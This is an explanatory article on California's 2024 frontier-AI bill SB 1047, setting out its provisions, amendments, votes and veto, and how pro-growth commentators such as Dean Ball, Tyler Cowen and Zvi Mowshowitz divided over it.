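# How pro-growth and progress-oriented commentators divided over California's SB 1047

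## What SB 1047 required and how it ended

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. It would have required companies that train such models to write plans for preventing them from causing a catastrophe, test them before release, and answer to the state's attorney general if they were careless. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. The legislature passed it that August, but it never became law.

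Trade associations opposed the bill and AI-safety groups supported it, as expected. More surprisingly, it divided progress-oriented commentators, the writers, think tanks and investors who argue publicly for faster technological and economic growth. These commentators come from several overlapping groups. Some are associated with "progress studies", a field that the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, proposed in 2019. Others are housing and infrastructure reformers who call themselves YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard") or advocates of "abundance". The rest include free-market think tanks and venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, who argued in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that any slowing of AI would cost lives. They disagree about taxes, unions and many other issues, but they all believe that rich countries have let permits, reviews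 and cautious regulators block things worth building.

Commentators are included here if they have a record of arguing for growth in general. The Chamber of Progress is excluded despite its name because it lobbied against the bill as a trade association for technology companies. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks advanced AI could well kill everyone, but he is included because he also founded a small think tank that campaigns against shipping restrictions and other barriers to growth.

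Senator Scott Wiener had reason to expect support from pro-growth commentators because he had spent his years in the Senate limiting cities' power to block new homes. His SB 35 of 2017 required cities that had fallen behind on their state housing targets to approve qualifying apartment buildings without discretionary review, and YIMBYs considered him about the best legislator they had. But some of the people who had cheered him for removing permission steps from housing thought SB 1047 would add them to AI. Wiener rejected that reading. In the press release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, he called the bill "a light touch, commonsense measure" that wrote into law what the largest AI companies had already promised voluntarily.

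Three outside organisations were the bill's "sponsors", which in Sacramento means that they helped him to draft it and campaigned for it. None of them came out of the housing movement. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit whose one-sentence statement of 2023 ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Encode Justice is a youth-led group that works on AI policy. Economic Security Project Action is better known for its campaigns on guaranteed income and corporate power. It worked on SB 1047 through its California branch, whose director, Teri Olle, backed the bill as a way to "hold Big Tech accountable".

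### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version that both houses agreed on and sent to Newsom, applied to "covered models". Until 2027, a model was covered if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP) and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices when training began. A model was also covered if someone made it by fine-tuning a covered model, that is, training it further on new data, with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations costing more than $10 million. A model had to meet both the computation and cost thresholds, so one trained with 10²⁷ operations for $80 million fell outside the bill. Developers estimated the cost themselves, but the estimate had to be reasonable.

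*SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that the most advanced models of the time used roughly a tenth of that computing power. By that estimate, the bill covered no model then on the market. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency was to reset the computing thresholds every year. If it missed its deadline, the original thresholds would stay in force. It could not change the dollar figures, which would be adjusted only for inflation.

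A developer also had duties concerning "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. They also included copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Read literally, that clause left out a copy fine-tuned for $1 million, which was not a covered model either. This may have been a drafting error. The enrolled text required courts to construe the act liberally to serve its purposes, so a judge might have corrected the problem, but it is unclear how.

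The duties were all aimed at "critical harm", which came in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or for which it gave precise instructions;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, where the same conduct by a human would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence;
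- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere did not count, and neither did harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed. The definition excluded deepfakes, biased hiring tools and lost jobs, which are the usual subjects of AI bills. The last item in the list was the loosest because it left a court to decide what other harms were as serious as a cyberattack costing half a billion dollars.

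### What a developer had to do

Before training a model, a developer had to have protections against theft and tampering, including by attackers as sophisticated as those governments employ, and a way to shut the model down. It also had to adopt a safety and security protocol, which was central to the bill.

The protocol was a plan that the developer wrote for itself. It had to specify protections that, if they worked, would meet the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reasonable care means the caution a sensible firm would take in the circumstances. The protocol also had to set out a testing procedure, explain how the tests accounted for later changes to the model, and describe the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. All this had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the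 developer had complied. The developer then had to follow the plan as written, put senior staff in charge of compliance, review the plan every year and publish a copy. It could black out passages to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information, but the attorney general could ask for the full version.

No official had to approve the protocol before training started, and the committee analysis correctly stated that the bill created no licensing regime. But the bill's one outright prohibition barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause such harm and record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. It also had to take reasonable care over safeguards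 and ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it.

The shutdown duty caused more alarm than its final wording warranted. In the February draft, "full shutdown" covered all copies in the custody or control of "a person", without saying which person. People who published open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter) feared that they would have to build in a kill switch. Under the enrolled text, a developer had to be able to stop the training run, the model and its derivatives only where it controlled them, so the duty did not apply to copies on other people's machines. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

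The bill also required each developer, from 1 January 2026, to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance, the first within 30 days of the model's release or first real use. Developers had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. An incident meant an event that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, for example because someone had stolen the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), important controls had failed, or the model had acted without a user's request.

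The whistleblower section was broader than the rest of the bill. It barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing an employee who had reasonable cause to report to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner that the company was breaking the rules, or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of such a risk were protected even if the model was not a covered one and the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person who complained a monthly update.

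Two provisions concerned computing power. The first required the operator of a large data centre to check the identity and payment method of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, and to assess whether the customer meant to train one. The operator had to keep the records for seven years and be able to cut the customer off. The duty applied to clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full capacity, would reach 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. The second provision set up a 14-member consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, to be housed preferably within the University of California. CalCompute depended on money the legislature had not yet approved, so the bill committed the state only to planning it.

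### Who could enforce it

The bill gave enforcement to the attorney general, who could bring a civil suit over any violation and seek an injunction, damages, punitive damages and legal costs. Developers could also be fined up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model just over the cost floor, that is about $10 million and then $30 million. These fines applied only from 2026, and only where a violation had caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a *critical* harm. Data-centre operators faced much smaller fines of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a ceiling of $10 million on related violations.

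In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court was to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how closely the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of firms with similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. None of these factors was conclusive. A developer could not use a contract to shift its liability to customers, and a court could disregard a corporate structure that a company had set up to avoid responsibility.

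### How the text changed between February and August

Much of the confusion about SB 1047 comes from people arguing about different versions of it. The heading of the 5 June text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lists six rounds of amendment, and LegiScan's page *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists four more, the last on 22 August. The table compares three versions: the bill as Wiener introduced it, as the Assembly's privacy committee proposed to amend it on 18 June, and as enrolled.

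| | February | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost floor** | None; 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | $100 million as well as 10²⁶ operations | $100 million, plus a $10 million floor for fine-tuned models |
| **Frontier Model Division** | New office in the Department of Technology | Moved to the Government Operations Agency, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models | Gone; a nine-member board approves the agency's rules |
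| **Perjury** | Applies to a developer's certificate that its model is safe | Applies to certificates of compliance | Gone; an officer signs a statement |
| **Standard of care** | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" of a dangerous capability, or follow a protocol that gives "reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm |
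| **When the state could sue** | On reasonable cause to believe there was a violation; injunctions needed harm or imminent threat, fines did not | Much the same | Over any violation; the large fine needs harm or imminent threat, injunctions do not |

The cost floor added in June changed which models the bill would cover as technology improved. A run of 10²⁶ operations was expensive even without a floor, and the day after the bill appeared, Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, described its targets as systems that would cost over $100 million to train. But the February bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), set no minimum cost. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match the benchmark scores of a 10²⁶-operation model, and any model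 "of otherwise similar general capability". As training methods improved, those clauses would have covered ever cheaper models. Under the June floor, a model of the same size could drop out of the bill as computing got cheaper, and only the legislature could lower the floor to keep such models covered.

Opponents had asked for certainty that small developers were exempt, and this amendment gave them much of it. Some supporters complained that a law confined to the largest and best-funded models would not last, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the June amendments one by one and treated most as clarifications, but singled this one out as the change that "severely weakens" the bill.

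The June committee also abolished an exemption in the February bill, which had let a developer escape most of the duties by certifying under penalty of perjury, before training began, that its model would have no hazardous capability. The California Chamber of Commerce had reasonably objected that nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. After the change, every developer of a covered model would have to do the risk assessment. The penalty of perjury still applied to certificates of compliance until August.

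The August amendments removed most of what had looked like a new regulator. Wiener accepted them after letters from critics including Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The February bill would have given the Frontier Model Division power to issue safety standards, accredit outside certifiers, charge fees and advise on states of emergency. The August version had no Division. Instead, an existing agency would write the thresholds, the auditing rules and some guidance. A board would vote on them, with seats for the open-source community, the AI industry, academics and experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The bill also no longer required developers and data centres to publish uniform price schedules, as early drafts had.

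The effect of changing the standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" is harder to judge. From June onward, the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only as not requiring full or practical certainty. Courts use "reasonable care" as the test in ordinary negligence cases, so lawyers could consult past decisions, although none concerned anything like a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time).

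The August text still allowed enforcement before harm, although people often describe it as having ended it. The February bill allowed injunctions only in cases of harm or imminent threat and put no such condition on fines. The enrolled text moved that condition from injunctions to the large fines. A developer that had hurt nobody was safe from the large fine, but the attorney general could still take it to court over a missing or worthless protocol and ask a judge to order it to comply.

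### The votes and the veto

Published vote counts for SB 1047 disagree, and some accounts report the Senate's first vote as its last. The Senate first passed the bill by 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's tracker. That nearly unanimous vote, which supporters could cite in the spring, was for a version without the cost floor, the mandatory audits or the August changes. The Assembly's privacy committee approved the bill in June, and its judiciary committee approved it on 2 July. The full Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to the legislature's record, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's amendments by 30 to 9 the next day.

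Some sources give other figures for the Assembly vote. Ghaffary (2024), reporting for Bloomberg that evening, gave 41 to 9, as did the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) a day later. Senator Scott Wiener's press release gave 49 to 15. For the final Senate vote, his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave 29 to 9. The figures probably differ because California legislators may add or change their votes after the roll call as long as the result stands, so a count from the floor goes out of date within hours. FastDemocracy's page on the bill, which lists the Assembly's ayes by name, matches the official count of 48.

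The bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September 2024. He vetoed it on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner.

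## The case that the bill would hold back AI progress

Dean Ball made the most detailed pro-growth case against SB 1047, and other opponents published it, quoted it and recommended it to their readers. Ball had directed a programme on state and local government at the Hoover Institution. According to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, on whose board he sat, he joined the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, in 2024. He read Wiener's bill the night he learned it was out, and attacked it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, under the title *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. He wrote in the first paragraph that he admired Wiener's work on housing.

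Ball's main worry in February was the clause that extended the bill to any model of similar performance. He pointed out that the model behind ChatGPT in 2022 had hundreds of billions of parameters, and that by early 2024 developers were releasing open models that did as well with a small fraction as many. If the same thing happened at the frontier, a startup that found a cheaper way to build a top model would have the same duties as OpenAI. This was a fair reading of the draft, and the cost floor added in June fixed the problem.

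Like the California Chamber of Commerce, Ball argued that nobody could vouch for a model's safety before training it. Suppose a hacker with poor English tells a chatbot that he is the IT director of a wastewater plant and needs an email asking staff to reset their passwords. The chatbot writes the email, and the hacker adds a malicious link. Ball got GPT-4 to write such an email, and asked how a developer could "reasonably exclude" this kind of use in advance. The example is weaker than it looks, because the draft counted a capability as hazardous only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without the model, and a hacker can find other people to write an email. Ball's point about timing was stronger, since models often acquire abilities in training that their developers did not forecast.

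### What Ball still objected to in August

Ball hoped the August amendments would produce a compromise. He thought Anthropic's letter to Wiener was sensible and was glad Wiener took it seriously. But in a Hyperdimensional post on the amended text, he wrote that his main criticisms, which concerned the regulator, the standards and open models, had hardly changed since February.

Ball had expected the Frontier Model Division to be a "political economy nightmare". AI threatens the livelihoods of lawyers, teachers, doctors and public employees, who have a lot of political power, and he thought an inexpert office with discretion over AI would give in to them. The Division was gone by August, but he thought it effectively still existed because the Board of Frontier Models kept its most important functions. These included a role in issuing guidelines on model safety, which he expected developers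 to treat as rules whether or not they were binding.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz (2024) considered this worry mostly out of date. Nobody had to follow the guidance, and the new board had no way to bring cheaper models under the bill. One unconvinced reader predicted that the board would drift into advising companies on misinformation and deceptive images. Ball's "all but name" seems too strong for a board that had lost so much of its power. Still, a court deciding whether a developer had been careful would probably have looked at official guidance, which would have given the guidance some force.

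Ball objected that the bill required developers to meet standards that "simply do not exist". The February draft required some developers to implement all relevant guidance from the state, the federal standards agency NIST, other standards bodies and recognised experts, but did not specify what to do if these disagreed. The August text instead required reasonable care, which Ball still found murky. Users could already trick nearly any model into giving some instructions for a cyberattack, and a court would have to decide, after the event, whether those instructions had been "precise" enough to count under the bill.

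Ball had hoped that the safety and security protocol would settle such cases. As he read Anthropic's proposal, a developer whose model caused a critical harm would be liable if its plan was weaker than its competitors' plans, which would have given companies a standard to aim for. The enrolled bill instead made the plan one of several factors for a court to weigh, and Ball feared that the result would be close to strict liability, under which a developer is responsible for harm even if it was not careless. He added that some safeguards might make a model perform worse and that the bill did not address such trade-offs. Mowshowitz answered this last point well by noting that reasonable care already requires a court to weigh burdens against benefits. He had a weaker answer for developers who wanted to know beforehand what a court would decide, arguing only that a fixed checklist or official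 approval would be worse.

Ball wrote that the bill left open models in "a kind of purgatory". It did not ban them, but a developer would have to take reasonable care that other people's fine-tuned versions did not create an unreasonable risk, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Each year the developer would also have to tell the attorney general how its precautions might fall short. Ball thought this would force developers of open models to admit that their models were less secure than closed ones, and he expected officials to use that admission. He was thinking more of future frontier models than of those already released.

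Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, whether the developer is a lone programmer or a trillion-dollar company. Ball credited software's success to these waivers and the freedom to release things without permission, which he considered foundations of the digital economy. He saw SB 1047 as a light attack on them, but thought even a light attack needed strong justification, partly because regulators might go further.

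Ball also objected that California was taking on work he thought belonged to the federal government. Developers test models for weapons risks with federal agencies, and some of the results may be classified, yet the state's attorney general could ask for an unredacted safety plan. (Mowshowitz noted an exemption for conflicts with federal contracts, which would have covered some of these cases.) The board had to include an expert on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Ball suggested that this requirement showed the job was a federal one. He also thought that one bill should not cover frontier models, data centres, whistleblowers, audits and a public computing cluster.

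### The 1984 Macintosh

Ball opened his August post by imagining that, around the time Apple launched the Macintosh in 1984, a legislature had made computer manufacturers legally responsible for any major harm that anyone did with a computer. He did not claim to know how the industry would have developed, but he was sure it would have turned out worse, and he thought Wiener knew this too.

He had been using versions of the comparison for months. In February he asked whether Apple could guarantee that a MacBook it had not yet built would never cause substantial harm. In April he asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if they had needed to promise, under threat of jail, that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. In the Orange County Register, he likened the bill to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers had driven a Mustang. Chamber of Progress' *SB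 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes that passage.

The premise is that AI is a general-purpose tool, like the computer. People can use a computer to keep a hospital's records or to attack them, and its maker cannot know at the time of sale which they will do. If the law holds the maker liable for the harm, the maker has reason to restrict the machine, monitor its customers or not build it. Society then loses uses that nobody has thought of yet, and nobody can measure the loss because those uses never appear. On this view, the law should pursue the person who commits the crime with the tool rather than its maker.

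Supporters of the bill could reply that it was much narrower than Ball's imaginary law. Under the liability rule, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson summarised it in *In Support of SB 1047*, a company could be sued if it had failed to take reasonable precautions and its AI then caused a catastrophe, which was presumably true already. Mowshowitz stressed that the "materially enable" test narrowed the rule further. A 1984 law closer to SB 1047 would have made Apple write and publish a plan for preventing mass deaths and half-billion-dollar disasters, and let the state sue if Apple had been careless. That might still have been a bad law, but it is much harder to say that it would have changed the history of computing.

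When Ball brought up Jobs and Wozniak in April, the bill had no minimum cost, so it might conceivably have covered two founders with a clever method. By August it had a minimum that nobody working in a garage could have reached. The Macintosh was a better example for the amended bill, since Apple was a large public company by the time it released the computer.

Another reply is that the law does not treat all tools alike. People may buy chainsaws freely, even though some will misuse them, but they may not buy bazookas freely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Proposed California SB 1047* wrote that we have to find out which of the two a given AI product more closely resembles, and that the bill proposed a way to do so. This is closer to the real disagreement than the argument about liability is. Ball's comparison works if a model adds little to what a criminal could already do with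 a search engine, but not if the model can take a novice most of the way to a biological weapon, which no Macintosh could do. Testing would help to show how much a model adds, and Ball did not object to all such oversight. He mentioned in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that he favoured reporting requirements for frontier models.

Ball conceded that AI might be nothing like the computer. Models might become so dangerous that releasing them without extensive government-mandated testing would be wildly irresponsible, and a rich company such as Meta might release one anyway for commercial reasons. In that case, he wrote, the amended SB 1047 would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He thought this could happen within a month, within ten years, or never, but that it had not happened yet and policy should respond to known facts. He considered the opinion of Geoffrey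 Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who warns of catastrophe, to be some evidence but nowhere near enough.

This large concession means that Ball's opposition depended on a judgement about what models could do in August 2024 and how much proof a legislature should wait for. He said he would change his mind if the evidence changed. The concession fits awkwardly with the rest of his post, which ends by repeating that the bill was California's effort to strangle AI.

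### Tyler Cowen's broader objection

Cowen did more to spread Ball's argument than to add to it. Ball said his February post got most of its attention from a link on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes. In April 2024 Cowen published an email from Ball under the title *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. The email included the Jobs and Wozniak comparison, and Cowen added no argument of his own.

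His own view appeared the next month in a Bloomberg column, which Financial Advisor reprinted as *The AI Safety Movement Is Dead* (2024). He called the hundreds of AI bills pending in the states the biggest current obstacle to AI development, and mentioned "one in California that would require pre-approval for advanced systems". He also excerpted this passage on his blog in *The death of the AI safety movement?* (2024). If he meant SB 1047, which he did not name, his description was wrong, because the bill created no licensing regime. An early draft would have barred developers from beginning training if an unreasonable risk remained, but developers would have made that judgement themselves.

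Cowen's argument hardly depends on such details. He wrote that people worked out very few safety problems before inventing the printing press and the computer, and could not have done otherwise. They dealt with problems case by case. The press was a boon even though some dangerous books got printed. He concluded that the way to make AI safe was to build it, let people use it and improve it along the way. He also thought American lawmakers would rather live with the risks of American AI systems than face Chinese ones without a counterweight.

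As evidence that the danger was small, he noted that stock markets were at new highs and that top scientists were not publishing models of an AI apocalypse in *Science* or *Nature*. The market evidence is weak because investors cannot collect on a bet that the world will end, so prices would barely reflect a small chance of it. The historical argument is better, but it holds only for technologies whose early accidents are survivable, and the bill's supporters doubted that AI was one of them.

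Cowen's argument was broader than Ball's because it applies to nearly any law that sets safety duties before a product has caused trouble. Most of Ball's points were about this bill at that moment, and amendments or new discoveries might have satisfied him. Cowen did not rule out federal legislation, though. He expected the rush of state bills to end in a coordinated national law that was not too onerous, but admitted that a good one was uncertain.

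### The think tanks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published its criticism on 20 February 2024, less than two weeks after Wiener introduced the bill. In *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, it called the similar-capability clause largely unintelligible and objected to making developers predict a model's performance before training it. A developer that could not do so had to meet nine requirements, including being able to shut down all copies of the model. ITIF thought these rules would drive companies out of California or the country. It wanted a federal law that would set national standards and preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject.

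ITIF therefore objected to California regulating frontier models in this way, not to regulating them at all. As evidence that the federal government would act, it cited work at the Commerce Department, where NIST was gathering advice on standards and a new AI Safety Institute had opened. But that work was being done under an executive order from President Biden. Congress had passed no legislation on frontier models, so there was no federal standard that could override a state's.

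The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank on the American right, was more sympathetic to the bill's aim. On 29 May 2024, a week after the Senate passed the bill, the foundation published *California's Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* without a named author. It argued that a bill limited to testing and reporting rules for the largest models and the most severe risks would be "perfectly sensible". It proposed striking the vague language about similar models and asking for safety certificates before deployment instead of before training. It praised the whistleblower protections but opposed letting the Division fund itself with fees from the companies it regulated.

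It also made a version of the Macintosh argument. In 2000 a 15-year-old known as MafiaBoy knocked Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline with a simple attack. Estimates of the damage run from $7.5 million to $1.2 billion, so a $500 million threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. Yet nobody would have considered prosecuting Microsoft because he used a PC. The example shows how loosely people estimate such losses, but the bill's cyberattack clause concerned critical infrastructure, and a shopping site probably would not have qualified.

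In June 2024, after the bill had gained its $100 million threshold, two staff members of the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, signed the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024). They were Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy, and Taylor Barkley, its director of public policy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute and others also signed. The signatories acknowledged that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but expected it to gradually phase out open models near the frontier. They wrongly said that the "limited duty exemption" would force developers to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. The exemption was optional, and the Assembly's privacy committee removed it that same month.

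The signatories had a better point about the cost floor. The cost of a training run is not always clear, and computing gets cheaper quickly. One company might spend $110 million on a model and have to comply for as long as it offered the model, while a competitor six months later trained an equal one for $90 million and had no duties under the bill. The signatories called this nonsensical. Any fixed figure would have had some such effect, but it also gave small developers a rule they could rely on.

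The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposite complaint in *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, an op-ed on a version of the bill that still included the Division. It predicted that more small companies would cross the threshold as computing became cheaper. With a cost floor in place, that prediction is backwards, and the letter Thierer signed described the mechanism correctly. R Street also wrote that the Division could use a kill switch at its sole discretion, but the bill left the switch with the developer.

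Brian Chau, head of the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, was the harshest of these critics. In his newsletter, From the New World, he warned that the version the Senate had passed would entrench large companies, hand power to "unelected decels" (people who want to slow technology down) and imprison developers who failed to predict how others would use their models. He cited a legislative estimate that counties might spend hundreds of thousands of dollars jailing people for perjury. But perjury usually requires knowingly making a false statement, as Ball conceded in his exchange with Mowshowitz, so an honest mistake would not normally have sent anyone to prison.

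Chau focused more than Ball on the motives of the bill's sponsors. He called the Center for AI Safety an extremist organisation and inferred from its fear of extinction that the bill's purpose was to harm AI research. Ball also attacked motives, writing that the bill was really about making legislators feel important, but he believed the supporters who told him they considered the bill a bare minimum.

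By August, in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, Chau admitted that the bill had improved, above all on criminal liability. He still opposed it, saying its fines for researchers would be large enough to bankrupt any individual or small company. But an individual or small company could hardly have afforded to make a model the bill covered.

Much of what these groups attacked was gone from the enrolled bill.

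| Objection | Versions it addressed | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Vague wording about "similar" models could catch cheap ones | February to May | Gone since June |
| To escape most duties, developers had to certify safety before training, under penalty of perjury | February to early June | No such exemption and no penalty of perjury |
| Developers must be able to shut down every copy | February to May | Only copies they control |
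| A new Division would set standards and charge fees | February to early August | No Division; an existing agency and a nine-member board |
| Data centres must publish uniform prices | February to early August | Gone |
| Developers answer for what users do | All | Kept, as a duty of reasonable care |
| Congress should act instead | All | No amendment could meet this |

### Objections that no amendment could meet

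The August changes did not satisfy critics who opposed regulating models at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that SB 1047, unlike state measures on misinformation or discrimination, focused mainly on how companies develop a model. The R Street Institute considered this the basic mistake. In August it signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) with several trade associations, whose members had a commercial interest in the outcome. The signatories acknowledged that Wiener had accepted amendments in good faith, but said these could not fix the bill's fundamental problem, which was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". They also called the harms the bill addressed entirely theoretical.

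R Street argued in *California Rejects AI Regulatory Extremism*, published the day after the veto, that government should regulate what AI systems do rather than their underlying capabilities. The Federal Aviation Administration already oversees algorithms in aircraft, the Food and Drug Administration those in medicine, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration those in cars. In other cases, injured people can sue. R Street considered this combination of targeted regulation and lawsuits the better system, "despite many faults".

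This works well for a faulty autopilot, which has an agency responsible for it and victims who can be compensated. It is less convincing for the harms SB 1047 covered. No agency oversees a model before someone decides what to use it for, and a company that enabled a mass-casualty attack might be unable to pay for the damage. R Street also relied on lawsuits while opposing a bill whose central duty came from negligence law.

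Ball did not share R Street's preference for regulating uses. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, also published the day after the veto, he warned that such rules could require businesses to file paperwork whenever they tried something new with AI, and he thought Western governments were heading in this direction.

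## The case that the bill was a light rule for a few companies

Dean Ball wrote in February 2024 that he and Zvi Mowshowitz were largely on the same side about housing and nuclear power, but they disagreed about SB 1047. Mowshowitz read the bill clause by clause as it changed, and concluded in *Guide to SB 1047* that it was "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, reached a similar view with less legal detail. He had just finished two years' leave at OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Aaronson thought the bill "does remarkably little", considering how fiercely people were fighting over it. A company that spent more than $100 million on a model would have to notify the government and submit a safety plan. The bill would legally protect employees who raised safety concerns. The company could be sued if it took poor precautions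 and its AI caused a catastrophe. Elon Musk also backed the bill (Hetzner, *Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, 2024).

Supporters who usually distrust regulation argued that the bill covered only the few companies that spent very large sums on a model. They said these companies would write their own safety plans, and that most had already promised similar testing. They also argued that a modest law in 2024 would make a harsh one after a disaster less likely.

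### A rule for companies with $100 million to spend

In May 2024, Mowshowitz wrote a short version of his analysis for the magazine Asterisk, titled *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?* He expected the bill to affect only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps Meta, which was training a very large version of its open model, Llama. He wrote that a small developer would have no duties for years, and he thought one that eventually built a GPT-5-level model from scratch could "owe us some reports."

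Ball had already answered an earlier version of this argument. Mowshowitz had named the French company Mistral as another developer that might one day have to worry, and Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that Mistral was less than a year old and almost certainly had fewer than 50 employees. OpenAI had not been one of the "big boys" a few years before. Ball wanted many more companies to challenge the leaders, and he thought the bill would discourage them.

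The cost floor added in June dealt with most of this, since a company that can spend $100 million on computing can also afford lawyers. Mowshowitz expected the cost of 10²⁶ operations to fall below $100 million by 2027, after which the dollar figure would decide which models the bill covered. The state agency could exempt more models by raising the computing threshold, but it could not extend the bill to models that cost less than $100 million. Few people seem to have understood that the state could not lower the dollar figure. Mowshowitz heard of an informal survey in which only about a quarter of respondents were confident of this.

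Regulating only the most expensive models also appealed to people who were less committed to the bill. Kelsey Piper, a journalist who had written about it for Vox, said after the veto that there were "very good reasons" for singling out the costliest models, one being that new and small companies could then enter the market easily (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*). She also said there were reasonable arguments for and against the bill, so her remark supports the cost floor more than the bill as a whole. The host of the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution said in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047* that he had been inclined to support the original bill because it put the burden on frontier companies and probably would not have slowed practical use of AI much. He thought the amended version was less ambitious but probably better.

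The bill became more burdensome in one respect for the companies it covered. In May, Mowshowitz was counting on an exemption for models no more capable than ones that developers had already shown to be safe. If the best models of 2024 proved harmless, a company that matched them in 2025 could skip most of the requirements. The committee removed that exemption in June, partly because critics had attacked it. A company that only matched earlier safe models would then need a protocol, tests and audits like any other covered company, although the reasonable care standard presumably required less when the risk was low.

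### Plans that developers would write themselves

The bill did not list the tests a developer had to run or the safeguards it had to build. Mowshowitz illustrated this with a joke in which Meta submitted a protocol saying that the company laughed at safety and that its staff had to laugh before every release. This would meet the bill's definition of a safety and security protocol, because it was a written procedure that the company bound itself to follow. It would then fail the next section, which required the plan to show reasonable care.

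Progress-oriented readers could point to American nuclear power as an example of how burdensome a "reasonable" standard can become. Nuclear plants must be as safe as is reasonably achievable, and many of these readers blame that rule for making reactors unaffordable. Mowshowitz argued that reasonable care, unlike the nuclear standard, weighs costs against benefits.

Ball had brought up nuclear power months earlier for a different purpose. Mowshowitz had complained that critics wrongly imagined regulators enforcing every law to the letter. Ball replied that anyone who had tried to build a nuclear plant knew that they often do. Where officials do have discretion, he wrote, what matters is who exercises it, and settling the meaning of a new law in court takes money and time that young companies lack. The change to "reasonable care" in August weakened his point about litigation, since courts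 already knew the standard, but it did not address his concern about who exercises discretion. California's attorney general, an elected politician, would have chosen which companies to sue.

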